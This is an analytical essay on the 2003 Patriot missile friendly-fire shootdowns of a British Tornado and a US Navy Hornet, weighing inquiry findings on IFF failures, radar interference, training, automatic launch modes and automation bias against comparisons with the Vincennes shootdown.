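The crew had to decide only about the track that seemed to be coming at them, not examine all fifty, which would have been far too many for two people in a minute. But with no data link to their battalion, they had little to check that track against. The board thought that with a wider picture of the airspace, the crew would probably have recognized the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed. They could have asked the battalion by radio, but that takes time, and they believed a missile was on its way.

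How much time the crew had is uncertain. The board put it at about one minute, but The Cove says that three minutes passed between the classification and the Tornado's destruction. The Patriot missile's flight accounts for only part of the difference, since at an average of one kilometre a second the missile would have covered 25 kilometres in 25 seconds. The crew may not have noticed the symbol at once, or the board may have counted only the time in which a shot could still have stopped a real missile.

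Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado. The board found that the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the aircraft's flight path changed. But the crew had learned to engage early and trust the system, and if the track had been a real missile, they could have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting.

The press described the crew as inexperienced, and The Register (2004) quotes a description of "inexperienced US troops, heavily reliant on technology to make decisions", but the board called them fully trained. Both descriptions can be true. The training covered threats in general but not Iraq's particular weapons or how to recognise a false alarm, so a soldier could complete it without ever having to question whether a missile symbol was real.

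### The board's eight contributory factors

The board listed eight contributory factors. Five concerned Patriot: its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, the rules for engaging them, its firing doctrine and crew training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three were the Tornado's faulty IFF, the control of the airspace, and the instructions given to aircrew.

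The crew had obeyed the rules of engagement, but the board criticised the rules for doing too little to stop a crew from firing in self-defence at a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

The board found that the Tornado had followed the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, published before the inquiries had reported, said the aircraft had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft. Whoever wrote the return procedures had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or which way their missiles were likely to fly. If they had, the Tornado might have taken another route.

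Divided command may have contributed to this. An American-led centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of all air defence, but the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Liaison staff worked in both headquarters, yet the board found a breakdown in planning and communication.

There was also a procedure for aircraft whose IFF had failed, but a crew who did not know about the failure would not know to follow it. The board said the instructions on flying without IFF were misleading.

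Central Command put more weight on the transponder. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that it concluded the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft, and that the crew had not been negligent. The failure was necessary for the accident, but it does not explain why a battery would treat an aircraft that gave no IFF response as a missile. The British minister Ivor Caplin told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, which allows for both explanations (Caplin, 2004).

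### An F-16 attacks a Patriot radar

On 24 March, a day after the Tornado's loss, another Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf, in Iraq. The F-16's pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar. No Americans were hurt, according to Fox News. The Patriot crew that killed the Tornado's two airmen had fired because they feared this kind of missile.

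A fighter's warning equipment alerts the pilot when a radar switches from searching to tracking the aircraft, but it cannot show what the radar's operators intend. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the pilot believed the radar had targeted him, and it had in fact locked onto his aircraft.

It is less clear whether the pilot knew the radar was American. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* presents the attack as a sign that Air Force pilots had lost patience with the Army's missile crews, which suggests he knew. But the warning would have been just as alarming if he thought the radar was Iraqi.

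The soldiers at the battery may not have seen the F-16. According to Government Executive, they had left the system on automatic so that they could take cover, and it misidentified the aircraft as hostile. If so, the amount of traffic on their screens did not matter, because nobody was there to check the track.

Trench Art quotes the air-power analyst Benjamin Lambeth, who wrote that Patriot radars also locked on to "more than a few" allied aircraft. Their crews manoeuvred hard, dropped chaff (metal-coated material that confuses radar) and made "frantic calls" to radar aircraft to get the battery to break its lock. Having to call a third party shows how poorly aircrews and Patriot batteries were connected. An Army briefing on lessons from the war, obtained by Government Executive, recommended giving air defence controllers a better way to talk directly to aircraft.

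Trust between the services was understandably low by the end of March, because pilots had seen Patriot kill two allies and had no quick way to tell a battery it was making a mistake. White wrote to his family about the "airborne highways" that kept aircraft apart and away from the Patriots, and UPI (2003) lists avoiding those missiles among his main concerns. His father told Riggs that the news about the Tornado was the only warning the pilots had received.

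### Missiles that did not exist

Patriot crews had been seeing false ballistic missiles on their screens since before the invasion. Riggs was in Kuwait with the 5th Battalion, 52nd Air Defense Artillery, when soldiers in its operations centre saw a missile symbol. An employee of Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor, threw open the door and shouted, "Don't shoot! Don't shoot!" The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

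More often, the symbols matched no real object. Officers and soldiers said they had never seen anything like these false tracks before Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about the problem for higher headquarters, but Raytheon's trainer could not reproduce the tracks for crews to practise on. An internal Army report later found that a battery in Jordan had also seen them before the invasion, and that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

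The false tracks made the real ones harder to believe. After a battery shot down the first Iraqi missile on 20 March, a soldier in its control station admitted to wondering at first whether the missile was real.

Postol suggested in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft* that the radars were interfering with one another. A radar calculates an object's distance from the time between sending a pulse and receiving its echo. If two similar radars are close together, one can pick up the echo of a pulse that the other sent. It then measures the time from its own pulse and calculates the wrong distance.

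In Postol's example, the delay is a tenth of a millisecond. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so the aircraft also appears as a "ghost" about 15 kilometres further away, in the same direction.

Suppose that an aircraft is flying level at a height of 10 kilometres, and the radar is 20 kilometres from it.

| | Real aircraft | Ghost |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at first | 20 km | 35 km |
| Height at first | 10 km | 17.5 km |
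| Distance a little later, as the aircraft flies away | 25 km | 40 km |
| Height a little later | 10 km | 16 km |

The ghost is much higher than the aircraft and falls 1,500 metres while the aircraft stays level. It also moves faster across the sky, just as the spot from a turning torch moves faster across a distant wall than a near one. Because the ghost is high, fast and falling, the computer can mistake it for a ballistic missile.

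Postol called this a guess, and the simple case does not fully fit White's shootdown. With a constant delay, the ghost falls as the aircraft flies away from the radar, but the crew that fired at White saw a missile coming towards them. An approaching ghost would require a changing delay or a mixture of data from several radars. Still, the theory explains why the false tracks appeared when the Army put many Patriot radars close together with many aircraft overhead, and how a real aircraft could cause a false missile to appear somewhere else.

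### Launchers on standby

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look at each target before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could still choose a target, but it could not fire until someone brought a launcher back to ready.

Semi-automatic mode would have been a more obvious way to have a person authorise each shot, but commanders still had to expect ballistic missiles, which Hawley considers too fast for that mode. Standby was a compromise that kept the computer's speed and added a pause for people to think.

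The weakness was that it changed the effect of an ordinary order. In semi-automatic mode, bringing launchers to ready only prepares them to fire, but in automatic mode, with a target already selected, it removes the only thing preventing a launch.

The safeguard also depended on people at both the battalion and the battery. The battalion's tactical director gave the order, but the automatic setting was at the battery. When a missile seemed seconds away, the director had to remember how each battery was set.

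### The order that fired at White

Just after midnight on 2 April, White and another Hornet pilot were near Karbala, flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Below them, Patriot batteries were protecting the Army's 3rd Infantry Division as it advanced on Baghdad. Riggs had heard intelligence officers predict heavy attacks with chemical warheads in this area, so the crews had reason to expect missiles.

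According to the Washington Post's account of the Central Command summary, one battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and reported it to the battalion's command centre, whose staff also labelled it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the aircraft and made the same mistake. Its crew concluded that the missile was aimed at them and the troops they were protecting. With each report, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

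Riggs, citing unnamed sources, identifies the second battery as Echo Battery of the battalion he had travelled with. Its screens showed a launch point in Iraq, an impact point at the battery, and a sign that several batteries were tracking the supposed missile. The track did not look like any of the false ones the crew had seen before.

The agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it appeared. If interference between their radars had created the track, their reports of it were not independent. The reports aboard the Vincennes that the aircraft was descending had a similar weakness.

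The tactical director then gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first launcher to become ready fired, and two missiles left the battery. White radioed that he could see the launches as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment, Navy officials told his father. White tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

### Where Hawley and Central Command differ

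Central Command published only a summary of its findings, in December 2004. Hawley, who had worked with the Army's own inquiries, gave an account in 2017 that differs from the summary on substantive points.

| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw as a missile | White's aircraft | A false track caused by radar interference |
| Purpose of the order | To launch an interceptor quickly | To prepare the launchers |
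| Why the missiles hit White | They were aimed at his aircraft | They looked for a missile that did not exist and found his aircraft |
| Conduct of the crews | They violated the procedures for obtaining launch status | They did what they had learned to do |

Hawley's explanation of the hit depends on the missile being a PAC-3, the newest Patriot interceptor, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and tries to hit it directly. He thinks the seeker found nothing where the ballistic missile should have been and picked up White's Hornet, which was "simply in the wrong place at the wrong time".

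But in 2007, Hawley had written that Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, which is much closer to Central Command's version. Postol's theory could reconcile the two accounts. If the false track was a ghost of White's aircraft, the crews were in a sense detecting him, but in the wrong place. The ghost would also have been in the same direction from the radar as his aircraft, so it would be less of a coincidence that a missile fired at the ghost hit him.

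Hawley's explanation of the launch is more convincing because Riggs had reported much the same in 2004. Riggs's sources said that the order to bring the launchers up "cocked the gun" and started a sequence that led to an automatic launch. According to Central Command's summary, as quoted by NBC News, the command centre ordered the battery "to launch status and two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". That wording also fits an automatic launch, but it leaves out the link between the order and the launch, so a reader could easily assume that somebody had decided to fire.

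The tactical director's intention is harder to establish. According to the summary, the command centre's staff had to launch quickly, but they may have meant to do so only after one more check. Riggs's sources said the battalion's data recorders were broken, so investigators had no equivalent of the Vincennes tapes and had to rely much more on people's memories.

The inquiries also disagreed about blame. An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because it believed there had been enough evidence to stop the engagement after the launch. Hawley called this hindsight. He has a good case if the missiles really reached White in under ten seconds, since in that time the director would have had to realise that they had launched, understand that the target was false and order the battery to destroy the missiles. Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted.

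### What the crews could have checked

Echo Battery's operators could press a tab to see more data about the track, including whether it was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but according to Riggs, the missiles launched before anyone could do so. The standby arrangement should have given the operators time for this check, but the order to get ready eliminated that time.

A May 2003 news report, reprinted on the memorial page *Nathan Dennis White* (2004), says that Patriot was not designed to look for an IFF reply from a target it had identified as a missile, since missiles do not carry transponders. That cannot be true of every kind of missile, because the battery that shot down the Tornado did query it. If it was true of ballistic missiles, a working transponder could not have protected White once the computer had mistaken his aircraft for one.

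The sky was crowded with coalition aircraft, which flew more than 41,000 sorties during the war, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004). SpaceNews gives the period as 30 days, which makes nearly 1,400 sorties a day. Iraq launched only a handful of ballistic missiles in that time and flew no aircraft. Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times in *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that any aircraft over Iraq was therefore "almost by definition" American or British.

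But Echo's crew did not lose White's aircraft among many others. Their radar clearly showed friendly aircraft in the area, and the relevant tracks at the command centre were one missile and one unknown object. They had a few seconds to respond to a single convincing symbol.

The other Hornet was nearly shot down too. About 100 miles to the south, the crew of Alpha Battery saw its classification change from unknown object to ballistic missile and received orders to launch. They had more time because they were further back, and their officers delayed firing to examine the flight data. The pilot returned safely to the carrier.

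The next day, Echo's screens showed 15 ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the command centre and had the authority to fire on its own. This time its officers did not trust the system and held their fire. Riggs's sources believed the supposed missiles were friendly aircraft.

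## What did the reviews of Patriot conclude?

After the inquiries into the two shootdowns, reviewers looked at Patriot as a whole and asked why a system that had done well against Iraqi missiles had also killed three allied airmen. They agreed that Patriot was poor at telling friendly aircraft from enemy missiles, but they put different weight on automation, transponders, data links, training and the way the Army had bought the software.

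### Nine missiles out of nine

The Defense Science Board set up a task force in August 2003 under Michael Williams, a retired Marine general, and William Delaney of MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Over ten months its members heard from the Army's inspector general, the Air Force's friendly-fire investigators, Central Command and Raytheon. In a summary published in January 2005, they judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success".

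The coalition deployed up to 62 Patriot batteries, 40 of them American. Their crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Data from other sensors showed that eight of these engagements succeeded, and the task force thought the ninth probably did too. None of the nine missiles did any damage. The task force conceded that the missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But their short range made them harder to intercept, as did the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

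The Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War* cites an official history by the command in charge of the Patriot units. According to that history, Iraq fired at least 23 ballistic and cruise missiles, and Patriot crews engaged nine of them. Of the other 14, four were out of range, one exploded soon after launch, and at least three may have been heading somewhere harmless. The history did not explain why crews did not engage the rest. Patriot shot down no cruise missiles. Cruise missiles fly low under their own power and can look like aircraft on radar, so a crew that became more careful about aircraft might also let more cruise missiles through.

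### Two wrong shots in 41,000 flights

American Patriot crews had only nine real missiles to shoot at, and they also shot down two coalition aircraft, so two of their 11 engagements, or 18%, were mistakes. The error rate looks very low when measured against all coalition flights, at one in 20,500, because coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

The two figures are so far apart because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The task force put the ratio at 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. When real targets are that rare, a system that seldom makes a mistake can still be wrong in a large share of its shots. That share is the number of wrong shots divided by the total number of shots. The first, third and fourth rows below use invented figures for comparison, and all four rows assume 41,000 friendly flights.

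| Friendly flights per wrong shot | Real missiles engaged | Expected wrong shots | Share of shots that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,050 | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| 20,500 (as in 2003) | 9 | 2 | 18% |
| 451,000 | 9 | 0.09 | 1% |
| 20,500 | 198 | 2 | 1% |

Patriot would have had to be 22 times more reliable to get the share of wrong shots down to 1% against nine missiles. With no improvement, the share would also have been 1% if Iraq had fired 198 missiles at defended areas, though the same two aircraft would still have been lost. The 18% figure therefore depends as much on how few missiles Iraq fired as on how well Patriot worked. This helps explain why a largely automatic system could look acceptable to people planning for heavy missile attacks.

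For a pilot, one in 20,500 is the more relevant number, although it averages in flights that never came near a Patriot battery. It is also uncertain because it rests on only two events. If such mistakes happen independently, two in 41,000 flights is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 5,700 to one in 170,000.

The software misclassified aircraft more often than once in 20,500 times. Alpha Battery's crew, for example, held their fire when the software reclassified the second Hornet as a ballistic missile. The one-in-20,500 rate therefore counts only the mistakes that neither the software nor the people caught.

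The task force pointed out that with 60 batteries and 41,000 flights, Patriot could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely failure could kill someone. It wanted a better IFF system but also recommended protection that did not depend on IFF, such as safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### Silent transponders and unconnected radars

The first of the three shortfalls the task force named was Mode IV, the encrypted IFF reply, which had "performed very poorly". It had also performed poorly in many training exercises, and the task force was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

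A 2003 Army briefing on lessons from the war called electronic identification unreliable and said there were "too many points of failure", according to Government Executive. In earlier exercises, so many radars had queried aircraft at once that the planes' transponders jammed. The briefing recommended relying more on procedures, such as setting aside safe areas for friendly aircraft, and running the systems by hand.

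But poor IFF cannot be the whole explanation. If one flight in a hundred had given no valid reply, to use an invented figure, there would have been 410 such flights during the war, yet Patriot shot down only two aircraft. A silent transponder was dangerous mainly when the software also mistook the aircraft for a missile.

The second shortfall was in what the task force called situational awareness, here meaning how much of the sky a crew knew about. The task force found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis ships and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not routinely exchange data and agree on which track was which, though people tended to assume they did. It said the links and software for this were "simply not there", and that a battery could be "very much alone". Philip Coyle, the former Pentagon head of testing, had already reported in 1995 that the services used different message formats, terms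 and methods for matching tracks.

CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses American military operations, reports that a correct identification of Nathan White's Hornet was already on the network before Patriot fired at it. The crew of an E-3 radar aircraft had tracked the Hornet and reported it as friendly. Patriot was tracking it too, but as an unknown aircraft, and did not match its own track to the E-3's. The system then misclassified the Hornet as a ballistic missile.

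Knowing that White's Hornet was friendly might not have been enough to prevent the shootdown. If the supposed missile was a ghost created by radar interference, the crew would still have seen it on the screen next to the Hornet, even with a perfectly matched track identifying the aircraft as friendly. The Arms Control Association reports that the Army command's history also named interference between electronic signals as a possible cause of White's death.

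The third shortfall was the way Patriot worked. The system was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force thought this approach would be necessary under heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to the 2003 war. It recommended giving operators more control. It also expected future wars to be harder because crews would have to deal with aircraft and missiles at the same time.

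The summary mentions a "complex chain of events and failures" but does not identify which shortfall mattered most. It states that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

### From undisciplined automation to automation bias

The Army Research Laboratory's explanation centred on automation. In 2004 Major General Vane, the commander at Fort Bliss, asked its researchers how the air defence branch had reached the point where such shootdowns were almost bound to happen. The boards of inquiry had already reconstructed the two nights, so he didn't want the researchers to do it again.

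According to Hawley, who worked on the study, the team spent most of the summer and autumn reading the boards' documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss, and watching crews train and operate. They briefed Vane in October. The result was a causal model, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers automated functions without working out what this would do to the operators. Hawley calls this "undisciplined automation".
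2. Tests showed that the software misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix it, and the warnings did not reach the crews' training.
3. The Army taught crews to trust the system, drilled them in routines, and put inexperienced people in key posts.
4. The crews developed automation bias.
5. When the software mistook an aircraft for a missile, nobody corrected it in time.

The first step matters because automation rarely removes all the work. Operators must handle whatever the computer cannot, which in Patriot's case included noticing the computer's mistakes. Hawley writes that designers and testers paid little attention to which tasks would be left for operators, whether operators could do them, how to train them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

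An invented example shows why that last question is important. Suppose the software mistakes 20 friendly aircraft for missiles during a war. A crew that catches 18 of these errors lets two through, while a crew that believes every symbol lets all 20 through and does no better than the software alone. Hawley made this point in Armed Forces Journal, where he wrote that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can add up to a "de facto fully automated system".

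The automation bias model fits the Tornado shootdown well. The crew had to decide whether to fire, and they believed the missile symbol, which the British board found their training had taught them to do. The model fits White's death less well. It can explain why the tactical director believed there was a missile, but not why an order to prepare the launchers led to a launch. According to Hawley, the director did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. Someone who distrusted Patriot could have made the same mistake about the mode.

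The study also had limits. Vane had already complained of a "lack of vigilance" and an "absolute trust in automation" when he commissioned it, and Hawley had been warning about Patriot's automatic mode since 1992, so both men had a good idea of the answer before the work began. As Hawley describes the method, the team did not systematically compare crews that fired with crews that held back, which would have been the best way to find out whether excessive trust made the difference.

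Hawley stressed that "there really were no surprises" in the findings. Earlier research on automation had described the same kinds of error, which counts in favour of the model. But fitting a general theory to two known accidents is easier than predicting them, and many units had the same training and software without shooting down friendly aircraft.

### The Army board on training

The Army's board of inquiry was very critical of training. Its report is classified, but Hawley quotes from it. The board said that training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment", and that Patriot was too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". It also criticised a "fascination with and blind faith in technology" among Patriot's developers and users.

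The Army also certified crews on how well they did these drills. Hawley borrows the word "experiosclerosis" for the result, in which the routines a crew has mastered constrain it in combat. The drills did not teach crews to recognise when the situation no longer fitted the routine.

According to the Army briefing that Government Executive obtained, the Army had spent 12 years training the officers in Patriot's control stations mainly to deal with ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". A crew would have needed those skills to consider whether an apparent missile might be a Tornado coming in to land.

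This is the basis for Hawley's claim that the operators did what they had been trained to do. He traces the shootdowns to decisions that developers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before, without claiming that the operators made no mistakes.

The claim is well supported for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, since the British board and the Defense Science Board both described the same training. But Alpha Battery's officers, who belonged to the same branch of the Army, delayed firing to examine the flight data, which shows that Army training left some room for doubt. They had more time than Echo Battery's crew, who might not have been able to do the same.

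The time the Patriot crew had before firing on the Tornado is still in dispute. Hawley wrote in 2007 that they had less than ten seconds, whereas the British board said about a minute. He uses his figure to illustrate how little time crews have against ballistic missiles, but Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, so he may have mixed up the two cases. The difference matters to his argument because a crew with ten seconds could hardly have checked anything, however well the Army had trained them.

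### Should the tactical director have been reprimanded?

Hawley attributed the reprimand that the Army board recommended in White's case to hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more obvious than it was once it is known. The board faulted the director for not stopping the engagement after the launch, but it already knew the target was a Navy pilot and could pick out the clues that pointed to him.

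CNA criticizes what happened before the launch, and the objection that critics are relying on hindsight is weaker against this criticism. According to CNA, the Patriot operator who gave the order had not examined the track's data first. The operator also had not been monitoring the available information before the system misclassified the aircraft, including information that it was friendly. CNA relies on a 2005 study by its analyst Larry Lewis, who had also briefed the Defense Science Board's task force.

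If CNA is right, the director missed a check that was possible in principle, though perhaps not in the time available. The director also seems to have meant the order only as preparation, with the decision to fire still to come, and so would have had less reason to check everything first.

CNA concluded from the case that people should do more of the checking earlier, before anyone has to decide whether to fire. Friendly fire caused 19 of the 109 American casualties in the main fighting in Iraq, and much of it came from weapons that people aimed and fired themselves. At Nasiriyah on 23 March, American A-10 pilots attacked a Marine company after hearing that no friendly forces were north of a bridge, and killed at least ten Marines. Having a person make the final decision did not prevent the attack, because the pilots acted on a false report, much as the Patriot crews acted on a false symbol.

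### Seven levels of command

In his 2013 MIT thesis on the Tornado, McCarthy instead used CAST, a method developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. She thought most accident investigations stop too soon, after tracing a chain of events back to an operator's mistake and blaming the operator. CAST treats safety as a matter of control. Each level of an organisation is supposed to impose limits on the level below and receive reports back. The analyst asks which limits failed at each level, what the people there knew, and why their actions made sense to them.

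McCarthy examined seven levels, from the Patriot crew and the Tornado's airmen up to the combined headquarters in Qatar. He found that the crew and the airmen had each acted on a false but reasonable belief, the crew's about the missile and the airmen's about their IFF.

Someone at a higher level had decided to let the battery operate without a data link because troops at Camp Doha in Kuwait needed protection from missiles. McCarthy found no evidence showing whether the battalion had considered the risk to friendly aircraft when it allowed this. He also argued that the battalion could have used the radio relay to tell the crew to manually narrow the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles.

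On the British side, the ground crew had tested only Mode IV before take-off. McCarthy also questioned the evidence from the Rapier unit that checked departing aircraft. The unit had not logged a fault, but it had not reported the aircraft either, so its soldiers may never have queried it or may have overlooked the missing reply. He asked why no controller noticed during the whole mission over Iraq that the Tornado was not answering IFF queries. If someone had told the crew, they could have followed the procedure for aircraft without IFF. He recommended a check each time one controller handed an aircraft over to another.

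The thesis is useful because it shows how many people could have prevented the accident without changing Patriot's software. But McCarthy had no new evidence. He relied on the published British report and the Defense Science Board's summary, and he inferred some of his findings from what those documents leave out. CAST is also a poor tool for deciding which cause mattered most, because it directs the analyst to look for failures at every level but gives no way to weigh them.

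### Decisions made in the 1980s

In *Machine Failing*, Ding (2024) looked further back, at how the Army bought Patriot's software. Raytheon developed it by the waterfall method, in which the customer sets the requirements at the start, the contractor builds the system, and soldiers test it near the end, when basic changes are too expensive. Operators then have to cope with any remaining weaknesses. Ding quotes a congressional auditor who said in 1983 that the Army had gone ahead with production "even though test results identified major problems".

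Ding contrasted this explanation with two older theories. According to the first, which the sociologist Charles Perrow called "normal accidents", complex systems with closely linked parts will sooner or later fail in ways nobody foresaw. According to the second, organisations can avoid such failures if they value experience and learn from mistakes. Ding objected that both theories start too late, after a system has entered service, and that the Army already knew about Patriot's identification problems.

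Hawley also blames the waterfall method, but he calls the shootdowns normal accidents in Perrow's sense. The two views are compatible because the Army could have foreseen that Patriot would one day mistake an aircraft for a missile, but not that the aircraft would be a Tornado with a power fault, near a battery without a data link.

Ding is less convincing on IFF. He writes that the way Patriot interpreted IFF signals was central to the incidents, and attributes the poor performance to technology Raytheon developed. But the Tornado probably sent no signal for Patriot to interpret, and the Defense Science Board's summary criticises Mode IV as a whole without blaming Raytheon. Ding also counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16 incident, in which Patriot did not fire.

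### What the public evidence can show

Much of the best evidence is not public, and outsiders know some of it only through Hawley's quotations.

| Review | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| Army board of inquiry | Phrases that Hawley quoted | The classified report |
| Central Command | A summary | The full investigation |
| Defense Science Board | A short summary, and two recommendations that Hawley quoted | The classified full report |
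| Army Research Laboratory | Hawley's later accounts, and a general guide to automation | The board documents that the team read |
| McCarthy's thesis | All of it | Nothing, since he used only public sources |

The 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues is a general introduction to automation for commanders and designers. It attributes the shootdowns to misclassified tracks but does not reconstruct either incident.

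The reviews are also not fully independent of one another. Hawley read the Army board's documents, the Defense Science Board heard from the Army's investigators, McCarthy relied on the Defense Science Board, and Ding relied on both the Defense Science Board and an interview with Hawley. Their agreement that crews trusted the software too much therefore comes partly from the same few investigators.

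According to the British board, a working Mode IV would by itself have prevented the Tornado shootdown. A data link would probably have prevented it too, and narrower criteria for anti-radiation missiles might have. Requiring a person to authorise the shot would have changed nothing, because a person did authorise it. Automation still mattered, since the computer produced the false symbol and the crew had learned to believe it, but no review shows that it mattered more than the broken transponder.

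The case against automation is stronger in White's death. In semi-automatic mode, the order to bring the launchers to ready would not have fired a missile, and the crew would have had to decide to fire. They might still have done so a few seconds later, because they believed the track was real. A working transponder might not have saved White if Patriot did not query tracks it had classified as ballistic missiles, and a shared picture of the sky might not have removed a false track.

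This argument depends on Hawley's and Riggs's accounts of the launch and on CNA's statement that the system fired automatically. The Defense Science Board's summary supports the view that Patriot was too automatic for the 2003 war, but it does not describe the launch, so it cannot show that automatic firing killed White.

It is even harder to show that the crews had an automation bias. Measuring it would require knowing how often the software showed crews a false missile and how often they rejected it. None of the public reviews gives either number.

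## Did information overload cause both failures?

Information overload explains part of what went wrong aboard the Vincennes, but very little of the two Patriot shootdowns. People often group the cases together anyway. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, the engineer Mary Cummings (2006) blamed both on confusing displays. She called the Vincennes's display of information "inadequate and overly complex" and said Patriot's displays were also often wrong.

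### The cases on five points

| | Vincennes | Tornado | Hornet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume of information | Heavy for the captain and GW, lighter for the operators following aircraft | Up to 50 tracks, one of them an apparent attacker | One apparent missile and one unknown object at the command centre |
| Time to decide | 3 minutes 40 seconds | About a minute | Seconds |
| The machine's data | Position, height and speed right | Position right, classification wrong | Missile symbol wrong |
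| Source of the error | Operators | Software, which the crew believed | Software, then an order that set off a launch |
| What a sceptical check would have shown | A steady climb | A track that became a "missile" only when it began to descend | Possibly the speed of an aircraft |

Overload explains the Vincennes shootdown better than the Patriot fratricides. Without the gunboats and the jammed gun, Rogers and GW would have had attention to spare for the altitude on their own consoles. But if the Patriot battery had been following 25 tracks instead of 50, its crew would still have seen a missile symbol coming at them.

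Echo Battery is an even clearer example. On 2 April its crew saw one false missile on their screens, and the battery fired. The next day they saw 15, but they no longer trusted what the screens showed and held their fire.

Major General Vane's account suggests that Patriot crews also spent most of their watches with little to do. Hawley warns that when a system works well for a long time, operators skip checks they would otherwise make, which is a problem of too little activity.

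The overload explanation could still apply if even one report counts as too much when it takes ten seconds to check and the missile launches in five. This fits the definition, but overload then just means too little time, and showing the crew less information would not help them.

All three crews were short of time, but that alone does not explain the Vincennes shootdown. The crew had minutes, and reading the altitude twice would have taken perhaps ten seconds.

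Saying that Aegis was right and Patriot was wrong is also too simple. Aegis recorded Flight 655's climb and civil code, but it could not recognise types of aircraft and did not identify the flight as civilian. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, incorrectly states that it did. Admiral Crowe wrote in his endorsement of the U.S. Department of Defense investigation that nothing the sensors picked up clearly ruled out an F-14.

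Patriot also measured the Tornado's position well enough to hit it. In both cases the aircraft was misidentified, by people on the Vincennes and by software at the Patriot battery. White's Hornet may be an exception, because the crews may have been tracking a false target.

In each case, other people then accepted the label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a symbol, which is automation bias. On the Vincennes, GW trusted the men reporting to him, so a warning not to trust the computer would not have helped him.

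The check was easiest on the Vincennes, but it would not have proved the airliner harmless. The airliner was climbing towards the ship, and Crowe thought it could still have attacked. Cummings wrote, incorrectly, that it was climbing away from the ship, which would have made it look harmless. At Echo Battery a check might have been more decisive, but the missiles launched before anyone could make it.

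### Should machines decide more?

The usual remedies for overload and automation bias conflict. Giving the machine more of the work relieves overload, but the remedy for trusting it too much is to have operators do more of the checking themselves, which adds to their workload. Cummings advises against high levels of automation for decisions in changing conditions, and thinks a heavier workload can be worthwhile if it keeps operators engaged.

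The Vincennes shootdown is the best argument for letting machines decide more. Aegis showed the aircraft's altitude correctly, and Rear Admiral Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the Aegis data alone. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment*, use the shootdown to illustrate the harm of algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement even when the machine is more reliable.

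Aegis had given the crew no advice to reject, and an automatic Aegis might well have fired too. According to the Georgetown report, Aegis has settings that let it label aircraft by location, speed, course and IFF reply, and fire by itself at anything that meets preset conditions. In July 1988 those conditions would have come from the Navy, which told its crews to label every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An aircraft flying straight at the ship from Bandar Abbas, with no friendly reply, could easily have met them.

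A better argument for automation relies on testing. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Cummings proposes replacing the demand for "meaningful human control" of these weapons with "meaningful human certification". People would have to properly establish what a weapon can do before anyone uses it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also calls for certification, to be completed before the military awards a contract. It describes weaknesses such as brittleness as "upstream design problems, not operator problems".

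Certification is useful only if a bad result can keep a weapon out of service or restrict how people use it. The Army used Patriot in the 2003 war even though the Army's own tests had found that the software misclassified tracks.

Scharre (2018), in *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons that covers both Aegis and Patriot, explains that nobody can test every combination of circumstances a complex system might meet. To anticipate the Tornado shootdown, testers would have had to think of an aircraft with a power fault descending towards a battery that had no data link. But they could have learned that Patriot sometimes mistook aircraft for missiles without foreseeing all of those details.

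### Should people keep more control?

White's death is the best argument for keeping people in control, because in semi-automatic mode the order to ready the launchers would not have launched any missiles. Alpha Battery's officers did not fire on the second Hornet because they took the time to look at the flight data.

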